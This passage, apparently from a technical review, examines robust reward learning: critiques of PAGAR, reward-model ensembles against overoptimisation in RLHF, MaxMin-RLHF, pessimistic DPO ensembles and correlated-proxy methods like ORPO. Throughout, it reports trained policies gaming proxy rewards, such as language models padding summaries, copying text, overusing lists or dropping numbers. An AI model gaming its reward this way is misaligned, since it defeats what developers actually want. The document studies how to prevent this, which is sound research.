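| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 | 12.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 | 0 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 | 7.66 |

If the spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the difference is about 3.1 standard errors on Hopper, 2.4 on Ant and 1.4 on HalfCheetah. With only four seeds, the Hopper result is at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other two fall short. The HalfCheetah difference is the largest in the table but could be due to one bad run, since three RECOIL runs near 90 and one near 54 would produce RECOIL's average and spread. PAGAR-RECOIL's four runs were almost identical, so the improvement on that task may be greater consistency.

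These gains are hard to attribute to minimax regret, because the offline algorithm differs a great deal from the main one. It has no threshold δ and instead adds the regret loss to RECOIL's own loss with a weight of 0.001. RECOIL normally learns the long-term value of each action directly, whereas the PAGAR version learns a reward and adds the value of the next state. This change alone could affect the scores.

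The two policies also train on the same data with the same objective, which is to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out well. They differ only in chance factors such as their starting parameters and the order of the data, so the antagonist has no systematic advantage over the protagonist.

Nor does the offline regret loss measure regret. Zhou and Li describe it as a heuristic, and in the published version it has the form

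J = E_expert[r · u] + E_poor[r · w],

where u is between 1 and e, w is between 1/e and 1, and both depend on the ratio of the policies' action probabilities. If the two policies are identical, u and w are both 1. The antagonist then has no lead, but minimising J still lowers the reward on all the data, expert and poor alike. In effect, part of this loss is a mild penalty on high rewards. Zhou and Li give a different formula in the preprint, in which the second term is always zero, alongside the same table of results.

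### Missing controls and reception

None of the experiments isolates the effect of training on many rewards. The simplest way to isolate it would be to run PAGAR in one environment and vary only δ. If a larger candidate set protects against misalignment, performance on the transfer tasks should rise as δ moves away from δ* and fall again when the set becomes too large.

Another useful control would keep both policies and the shared trajectories and remove only the regret loss. Any advantage PAGAR had over that version would come from the adversary. An experimenter could also report how well the antagonist performs. If it did as well as the protagonist in the new layouts, the regret loss might be helping by changing the reward for both policies, and the protagonist's own training would matter less.

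Zhou and Li give the number of seeds only for the offline table. In the required NeurIPS checklist, they answered "yes" to the question about error bars but explained only that the curves are smoothed. Without the variation between runs, readers can't tell how reliable the differences in MiniGrid are. This is a serious gap because the results of adversarial imitation methods often vary a good deal between runs.

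Zhou and Li released the first preprint in June 2023, and NeurIPS published the later version in its main conference track in 2024. Independent evidence seems very scarce, with no well-known replication and few if any later papers that appear to use PAGAR as a baseline. The practical case for PAGAR therefore rests on Zhou and Li's own experiments, of which the transfer tests are the most relevant. Their code is public and the experiments take little compute, so other researchers could easily add most of the missing controls.

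## Several reward models in training language models

PAGAR infers its candidate rewards from demonstrations. Language model developers more often infer rewards from people's comparisons of answers, and can train several reward models on those comparisons to get several candidates. Most methods then combine the models' scores into a single reward, and few use regret.

### Training and using a reward model

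Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that already follows instructions fairly well. This model is the reference policy, π_ref. It writes pairs of answers to prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. A reward model, usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, then learns to predict these choices. If it scores answers y1 and y2 to a prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y1 is

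1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y2) − r(x, y1))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, a score lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

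With enough optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this "overoptimisation" using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the trained policy.

### Mean, minimum and penalised mean

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this set-up to compare one reward model with an ensemble of five. They combined the five scores for each answer in three ways:

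- Mean: the average score.
- Minimum: the lowest score.
- Penalised mean: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four models score an answer 4 and the fifth scores it −1. The mean is 3, the minimum is −1, and the penalised mean with λ = 0.5 is 1, because the variance is 4. If all five models score a second answer 2, the mean ranks the first answer higher and the other two rules rank the second higher. Taking the minimum protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. With the mean, a single model with a large enough error can give a bad answer the highest score.

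The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models in the main tests had 44 million each, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some tests, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling and n as high as 12,500, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% without the flipped labels and about 75% with them. When the labels were noisy, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

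Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced it, but prevented it only in combination with a small KL penalty, β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. In the noisy case, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but by only 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore led the policy towards answers on which the models disagreed.

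### Errors that every member shares

The five reward models came from the same pretrained network and the same data, which limited how much their mistakes could differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this matters. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times per task, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time.

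On a task of summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3% of cases, as judged by an even larger reward model. An ensemble that averaged its members' rewards reached 87.3% when the members shared one pretraining run and 90% when they came from five separate runs. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried a mean penalised by the standard deviation instead of the variance, and the minimum, which did worse overall, though the differences between the rules were small. Their comparisons came from people instead of a gold model, so their results are probably a better guide to practice than those of Coste and colleagues.

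They also found five kinds of reward hacking that even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. After training for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models favoured these changes, probably because they extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike any in their training data.

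Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², about as much as 1.7 independent models would. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5σ².

Taking the lowest score doesn't remove a shared error either. Suppose model j scores an answer q + c + u_j, where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the models make and u_j is the model's own error. The lowest score is q + c + min u_j, which still contains all of c. The shared error also doesn't affect the differences between the scores, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't correct it. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect c from the models' scores alone, because the scores would be the same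 if the answer were better by c. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that enlarging an ensemble leads to the right policy if the errors average out to zero, and otherwise to the best policy for the biased average reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which four language models from different developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and a policy trained on their average judgment. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average judgment kept rising. Taking the minimum judgment would have helped only if at least one of the four models had scored the bad solutions low. Another option, used in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is to give the adversary rewards that no trained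 model represents.

### The worst score for an answer and for a policy

Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each answer and then average over answers. The maximin value used earlier for the delivery robot instead averages each reward over everything the policy does, and then takes the lowest average.

Suppose two reward models score two answers, X and Y. The first gives them 3 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 3. Taking the lower score for each answer gives 1 for both, so every policy is worth 1. But a policy that gives each answer half the time averages 2 under either model, so its value under maximin is 2. If both models score a third answer, Z, at 1.5, the answer-by-answer rule selects Z, while maximin selects the even split between X and Y.

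The answer-by-answer minimum is never higher than the minimum over whole policies, because it lets the adversary switch models between answers. Allowing this switch makes sense if each model has its own scattered errors, since the first may overrate X and the second Y. If one of the two models is right about everything, the even split is worth 2 and the answer-by-answer rule is too pessimistic. The Lavaland planner involved the same choice between one worst-case reward for each step and one for the whole path.

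The answer-by-answer rule is easier to use because it produces an ordinary reward function, which any training method can maximise. Taking the minimum over the reward models' average scores for a whole policy requires estimating each average, and the reward to train on changes as the policy changes. It can also hide poor results on particular prompts, because a high score on one prompt can make up for a low score on another.

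### A common baseline for the scores

Either minimum means little unless the reward models share a zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for prompt x leaves the predictions unchanged. Such shifts can change a maximin choice, as in the robot example, and here each model can have a different shift for every prompt.

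Adding 10 to the first model's scores for X and Y makes them 13 and 11. The second model then gives the lower score for both answers, so the minimum selects Y. If the second model's scores rise by 10 instead, the minimum selects X. The comparisons can't determine which shift is right. After either shift, the mean still scores the two answers equally, but the penalised mean does not. The first shift, for example, raises the variance from 1 for both answers to 36 for X and 16 for Y.

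Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such constants make the minimum and the median meaningless. They add a small penalty to the training loss, η(r(x, y1) + r(x, y2))², which pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. The zero point for each prompt is then roughly the average quality of its training answers. Subtracting each model's average score for the reference policy's answers to the same prompt would also work. The problem doesn't arise for reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct.

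### One formula for the three rules

The penalised mean leaves λ for the developer to choose. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They replace the single score for an answer with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. An adversary can replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The lowest value of the average reward plus this cost is

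r̃(x, y) = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over p. The adversary's best choice of Q multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescales, so low rewards become more likely.

If β is very large, the adversary leaves p almost unchanged, and r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest reward with nonzero probability under p, which for an ensemble is the minimum of its members' rewards. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β).

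Hahami and colleagues give a numerical illustration but report no experiments. In the illustration, eight of ten reward models score an answer high and two score it low. If the high scores are 2 and the low scores are −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Effective reward r̃ | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.20 |

The approximation works well for large β. At β = 0.2 it is more pessimistic than the worst case, far below the lowest model score of −2. They still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. But a variance estimated from five models is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71%.

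In the simplest version of the theory, the adversary's β equals the β in the policy's KL penalty, which leaves nothing to tune. This default looks doubtful, because Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in PPO tests with a KL penalty of 0.01 or none, whereas the formula would set λ to 50 at β = 0.01. Hahami and colleagues accept that the two coefficients need not be equal, and suggest that tuning λ may compensate for inaccurate variances.

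The formula can use any source of p. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), for example, trains a reward model that outputs a distribution instead of a single score. One such model takes less compute than an ensemble, but errors in the data can still lead it to assign high probability to wrong scores, just as they can with an ensemble.

### The worst reward in a confidence set

The adversary can also choose from a continuous set of rewards around the fitted one. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with estimated weights ŵ_k and uncertainties s_k, and the set contains every w for which the sum of ((w_k − ŵ_k)/s_k)² is at most 1. The lowest reward in the set for an answer with features z_k is

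Σ ŵ_k z_k − √(Σ s_k² z_k²).

For example, suppose correctness has a weight of 1 ± 0.1 and length a weight of 0.5 ± 0.5, with each measured relative to a typical answer. An answer that is 2 units more correct has an estimated reward of 2 and a worst-case reward of 1.8. An answer that is 1 unit more correct and 3 units longer has a higher estimated reward, 2.5, but a worst-case reward of only 1.0, because the data provide little information about the value of length.

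Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this idea to features that a reward model has learned. They train the model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In the remaining features, reward-hacking answers were far from the reference policy's usual answers. Their method penalises this distance, with more weight on directions in which the usual answers vary little. They prove that applying the penalty is equivalent to optimising the worst reward in a confidence set. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from standard RLHF.

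This approach penalises unusual answers even when the reward models agree, so it could catch some of the shared errors that an ensemble misses. However, it also penalises answers that are unusual because they are very good.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a separate confidence interval for each answer's reward and change only best-of-n sampling. Their method returns the answer whose interval has the highest lower end, rather than the one with the highest estimated reward. They prove that its expected shortfall from the best choice falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons.

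### Worst-case ensembles in direct preference optimisation

Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of training a separate reward model. The best policy for a reward r under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Each policy therefore implies a reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO can also overoptimise, because it treats the implied reward as exact.

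PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), from Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, applies the minimum to these implied rewards. It splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a small add-on to the language model on each part, using a slightly more cautious version of DPO. The final policy is

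π_out(y|x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

The common baseline ζ_ℓ(x) is the average of log(π_ℓ/π_ref) over recorded answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the data.

Suppose two policies give three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and their baselines are equal. The smaller probabilities for each answer are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The third answer is now the most likely, although it wasn't the most likely under either policy. To sample from this combination, PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. In this example, it accepts half of the draws. When the policies disagree more, PEPO rejects more draws and takes longer to respond, so Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation, applied token by token, in their main experiments.

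PEPO provably does nearly as well as any comparison policy whose usual answers appear often enough in the data. The best guarantees for plain DPO require the data to cover the answers of every possible policy. Earlier cautious versions of DPO also avoid this requirement, but using them requires knowing how the recorded answers were produced, and developers often don't know this when the answers come from another company's model.

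The theorem covers only finite lists of prompts and answers, and it requires a large ensemble, such as 51 policies for 1,000 prompts with 10 possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure. In practice, two or three policies were enough for win rates to stabilise over training, whereas DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped. Larger ensembles did worse on two of the language models because each policy had less data. The table gives win rates against the initial model, with each method at its best epoch.

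| Language model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's advantage over these earlier cautious methods is unlikely to be chance. Some of that advantage may come from combining several policies, rather than from taking the minimum. Comparing PEPO with an ensemble that averages the same policies would separate the two effects. PEPO doesn't produce a single set of model weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

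### Uncertainty about one reward and disagreement between people

All these methods assume that there is one correct reward, which the reward models estimate with uncertainty. But people can also want different things. Suppose 60% of the recorded choices favour answer X and 40% favour answer Y. This could happen because everyone finds X slightly better but often makes mistakes, or because 60% of people always want X and 40% always want Y. In both cases, a reward model trained on the pooled choices scores X higher than Y by log(60/40), about 0.41. Only repeated choices by the same people can distinguish the two cases.

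More comparisons reduce uncertainty, but when raters disagree, they only give a more precise measure of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues allow for differences between raters by multiplying one shared reward by each rater's reliability, which can be negative for someone who tends to choose the worse answer. If a minority really has the opposite taste, this model can misclassify its members as unreliable.

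Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead learn a separate reward for each group of people. They prove that a single reward model trained on pooled choices must misrepresent a group with distinctive preferences, and that the lower limit on this error rises as the group's share of the data falls. Nobody needs to know in advance who belongs to which group. Starting from a chosen number of reward models, the method alternates two steps:

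1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes all of that person's choices most likely.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

It then looks for the policy that solves

max over π of min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and takes one PPO step to raise that average. It compares the groups' averages over all of the policy's answers, which suits the problem because each group's reward applies to every answer. Suppose one group scores answers X and Y as 3 and 1, and another scores them as 1 and 3. A policy that gives each answer half the time earns an average of 2 from both groups, although each answer suits one group better than the other.

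### Results and replies to MaxMin-RLHF

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated people preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The two preferences were compatible, so the test required little compromise.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the choices of 60 people from two groups. After four rounds, the method had assigned everyone to the correct group. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table covers three pairs of groups and shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's.

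| Method | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have trained on equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and there it leads by 1 to 8 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. The results support the claim that a single reward model neglects a small minority, but they are much weaker evidence that the max-min objective improves on a balanced dataset.

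The comparison between groups also needs a baseline, and Chakraborty and colleagues' main text doesn't specify one. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but it makes the other group the worst off, and the policy then trains only for that other group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining people's rewards ranks answers the same way for every reward that fits their choices only if the rule is a weighted sum plus a constant. The minimum isn't, so preference data alone can't determine how it ranks answers. Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy would remove the arbitrary constants. The scales would still be hard to compare, because in the Bradley–Terry model a group that chooses more consistently gets larger differences in reward, whether or not it cares more about the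 outcome.

*MPO* (2025) shows how MaxMin-RLHF relates to the more common weighted sum of rewards. The lowest of several average rewards is also the lowest weighted sum that an adversary can produce by choosing the weights. In the robot example, no fixed weighted sum could single out the robust mixture. With the KL penalty, however, every weighted sum has exactly one best policy, so one particular weighted sum has the max-min policy as its only optimum. Finding the right weights still requires solving the max-min problem.

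*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also has an adversary choose the weights, but gives them to the policy as an input, so one model can behave differently for different users. This avoids much of the compromise if the user's preferences are known when the model answers. Even then, the paper finds that training for the average case and for the worst case can lead to different policies.

Reward models can't settle whether the worst-off group should decide, because that is a question of fairness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling everyone's labels also aggregates preferences by an implicit rule, and that MaxMin-RLHF makes the choice of rule more explicit. People may also misreport their preferences to influence the model, a problem that *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) discusses for group feedback in general. Under max-min, a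 group could gain by pretending to be worse off than it is, whereas errors in a reward model don't respond to such incentives.

### How developers combine rewards

Language model developers often combine rewards that measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write that developers currently use weighted sums, constraints, or sums of individually normalised rewards. No well-known report from a major laboratory in 2025 or 2026 appears to describe training a released model on the minimum of several rewards. Laboratories publish few details of their reward systems, so some may use the minimum without reporting it.

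Li and colleagues show that adding rewards together can fail even when each reward is sensible. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns 1, but a problem is so hard that any correct answer must be long. A short guess earns 1 every time. A serious attempt that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, so training favours the guess. They prove that this happens, from any starting policy, under every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for achieving only one of them.

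This theorem does not apply to the minimum, which gives no credit for achieving only one. But in this example the minimum is zero for both the guess and the serious attempt, so training does not favour the attempt.

Their own method, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives full credit for a correct answer regardless of its length, and gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. A language model with 4 billion parameters trained this way solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four tries, compared with 22% when trained on the plain sum of the rewards. Its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. To decide which reward takes priority, the method trains briefly on each one separately and picks the one that changes the policy least. In all of their tests, this was correctness.

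## Training against every reward correlated with a proxy

An ensemble contains only the rewards that someone has trained. A designer with a single proxy reward can build a much larger candidate set by including every reward that correlates with the proxy to a chosen degree. That degree of correlation, a single number, determines which rewards are included, whereas PAGAR uses demonstrations to determine its set.

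### What makes a proxy reasonable

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose a proxy. Designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a reward that tracks their goal under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the goal is short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramp, so the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

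A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The reference policy could be one that imitates human drivers, for example. The two rewards can differ by any amount on pairs that the reference policy never visits.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes failures caused by a proxy that was never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. It also excludes policies that are mediocre but still better than the reference.

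Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition on five tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and language model training with a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the true reward. On every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visited, but optimising the proxy without restraint produced a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

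### ORPO and its penalty

The hacked policies mostly ended up in situations that the reference policy rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore penalises differences between the two policies' occupancy measures, here scaled to sum to one. Let L(s, a) be the trained policy's share of visits to a pair divided by the reference policy's share. The χ² divergence is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits. ORPO maximises

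U_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy over the reference policy's visits.

The penalty comes from a theorem. Let g be the trained policy's gain over the reference policy on the proxy, in units of σ. If the policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits, its gain in true reward is at least

(g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r,

measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

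Language model developers usually penalise the KL divergence between action distributions instead. That penalty differs from ORPO's in two ways. First, KL grows only with the logarithm of L. Both divergences are averages over the policy's visits, and a pair that the policy visits 100 times as often as the reference does counts as log 100, or 4.6, in the average for KL but as 99 in the average for χ².

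Second, the usual penalty compares the policies' choices in each state, but not the states those choices lead to. In the insulin simulator, the proxy rewards spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step acts much like the reference policy, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action distributions, including KL, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. But when a chatbot gives one answer per prompt, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent.

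In large environments, ORPO estimates L with a discriminator like GAIL's. It subtracts λL/√χ² from the proxy reward at each step and trains the policy with PPO. The table shows median true returns over five seeds, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
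| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The occupancy penalty did best on every task, with the largest advantages in Glucose and Tomato. But choosing the best weight required the true reward, which a designer would not have, so the table shows what each penalty can achieve with ideal tuning.

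### The worst correlated reward

ORPO optimises a lower bound on the true gain. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng find the exact worst case and train against it. Their candidate set contains every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation on the reference policy's visits.

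In other settings, maximin is sensitive to how each reward is shifted and scaled. Fixing the mean and standard deviation removes this sensitivity. Because every candidate gives the reference policy the same utility, maximising the lowest utility also maximises the smallest gain over the reference policy.

To derive the worst case, let P be the proxy and T the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's visits. E stands for an average over those visits.

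1. Split the true reward into a part along the proxy and a part unrelated to it: T = rP + √(1 − r²) · N. Here N has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with P.
2. The policy's gain under any reward is the average of that reward times L − 1. Its gain on the proxy is g = E[(L − 1)P], so its gain on T is rg + √(1 − r²) · E[(L − 1)N].
3. Split the change in visits in the same way: L − 1 = gP + D. The leftover D has no correlation with P, and its mean square is χ² − g². Since N has no correlation with P either, E[(L − 1)N] = E[DN].
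4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[DN] is at least −√(χ² − g²). The adversary reaches this limit by choosing N = −D/√(χ² − g²).

The guaranteed gain is therefore

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The term gP is the part of the change in behaviour that follows the proxy. The adversary can do little to make this part harmful, because the true reward must correlate with the proxy to degree r. But it can make the rest of the change, D, as harmful as that correlation allows.

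Suppose the reference policy divides its time equally among four situations, with proxy rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and r is 0.6. One policy divides its time equally between the first two situations, and another stays in the first. Both have a proxy gain of 1. The first policy has a χ² of 1 and a D of zero, so it is guaranteed to gain 0.6. The second has a χ² of 3, and its guaranteed gain is 0.6 − 0.8√2, or about −0.53. The worst reward for the second policy is −0.53 in the first situation, 1.73 in the second and −0.6 in the other two, and this reward still has a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy.

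A policy with a larger proxy gain of 1.5 is guaranteed about −0.16 when χ² is 4 and about +0.21 when χ² is 3. ORPO's bound gives similar figures here, −0.17 and +0.19. The two formulas in fact always agree on whether a policy is certain to beat the reference. Both are positive exactly when

g > √(1 − r²) · √χ².

ORPO and the exact formula can still rank policies differently, because ORPO penalises all change, including change that follows the proxy. For example, with r = 0.6, one policy might have g = 1.5 and χ² = 3, and another g = 0.5 and χ² = 0.25, so that the second policy's change follows the proxy completely. ORPO scores the first slightly higher, 0.11 to 0.10. The exact formula ranks the second higher, because it guarantees a gain of 0.30 and the first guarantees only 0.21.

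The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so a perfect optimiser would never return a policy whose guaranteed gain is negative. If the true reward is in the candidate set, that rules out reward hacking. The guarantee also holds if the true correlation is higher than r, as long as g isn't negative. However, for any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which no policy has a positive guaranteed gain, even though some policy improves both rewards. The two formulas agree in sign, so the exact version doesn't guarantee an improvement there either.

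### States the reference policy never visits

The correlation constrains rewards only where the reference policy goes. Elsewhere, the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily low, so even a policy that rarely goes there has no guarantee. For such a policy, L and χ² in the formula become infinite.

A perfect penalty would therefore confine the policy to familiar situations, even when an unfamiliar one is better. In practice, the penalty depends on a discriminator that may not detect an unfamiliar situation. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's original code updated the discriminator too little. In Traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4, the same as guessing, but fell below 0.2 with many more updates per round.

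For evaluation, they leave unvisited pairs out of the worst-case score and report separately how often each policy reaches them. In the continuous tasks, they count a pair as unvisited if the discriminator's output is infinite. They found no such pairs in Pandemic or Glucose, but acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed some.

### Tests on the five tasks

Liu, Sun and Zheng used Laidlaw and colleagues' five tasks. They report five seeds per method, although their table of training settings lists only seed 0. They tested ORPO and a version with their longer discriminator training, which they call ORPO*. They did not run ORPO* on the language model task because that task needs no discriminator. The results table gives true returns, with proxy returns in brackets.

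| Task | r | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 (1,474) | −666 (1,543) | −799 (1,501) | −750 (1,547) |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 (−12.0) | −12.8 (−10.6) | −11.1 (−11.1) | −11.0 (−11.0) |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 (−118) | −49,700 (−68) | −48,300 (−60) | −48,200 (−66) |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 (6.37) | 9.10 (9.10) | 7.96 (7.96) | 8.24 (8.24) |
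| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 (−0.29) | 16.51 (−0.23) | – | 16.32 (−0.21) |

Max-min beat the reference policy on all five tasks, but it beat ORPO only on Pandemic and, narrowly, on Glucose. The comparison favours ORPO because it was tuned on the true reward.

The results differ for worst-case scores, which are measured in standard deviations of the reward across the reference policy's visits. The reference policy scores zero.

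| Task | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

Max-min trains on this score, so it should do well on it. Its advantage over ORPO also comes partly from longer discriminator training, which accounts for most of the improvement in Glucose but far less than the new objective does in Traffic and Pandemic. In Tomato, ORPO* has the better score. Max-min reaches unvisited pairs about a third as often there, but counting those visits would put it ahead only if each had a reward below about −13,500 standard deviations. With longer discriminator training, the true return rose in Pandemic and Glucose but fell in Traffic and Tomato.

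Every max-min policy in the table has a negative score, so the reference policy is better by the method's own criterion, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them improves on it. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training started from a copy of the reference policy, which has a score of zero, and ended with a worse policy. The Traffic policy would need a χ² below about 14.5 to have a positive guarantee, but its score of −268 implies a χ² of about 80,000. Such a large value probably comes from a few pairs that the policy visits far more often than the reference policy does, and errors in the estimates of L could make it even larger.

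True return did improve, but this shows that the true reward was much more favorable than the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng also ran a milder test in Traffic and Pandemic, with 1,000 random rewards at each level of correlation. Max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of these levels.

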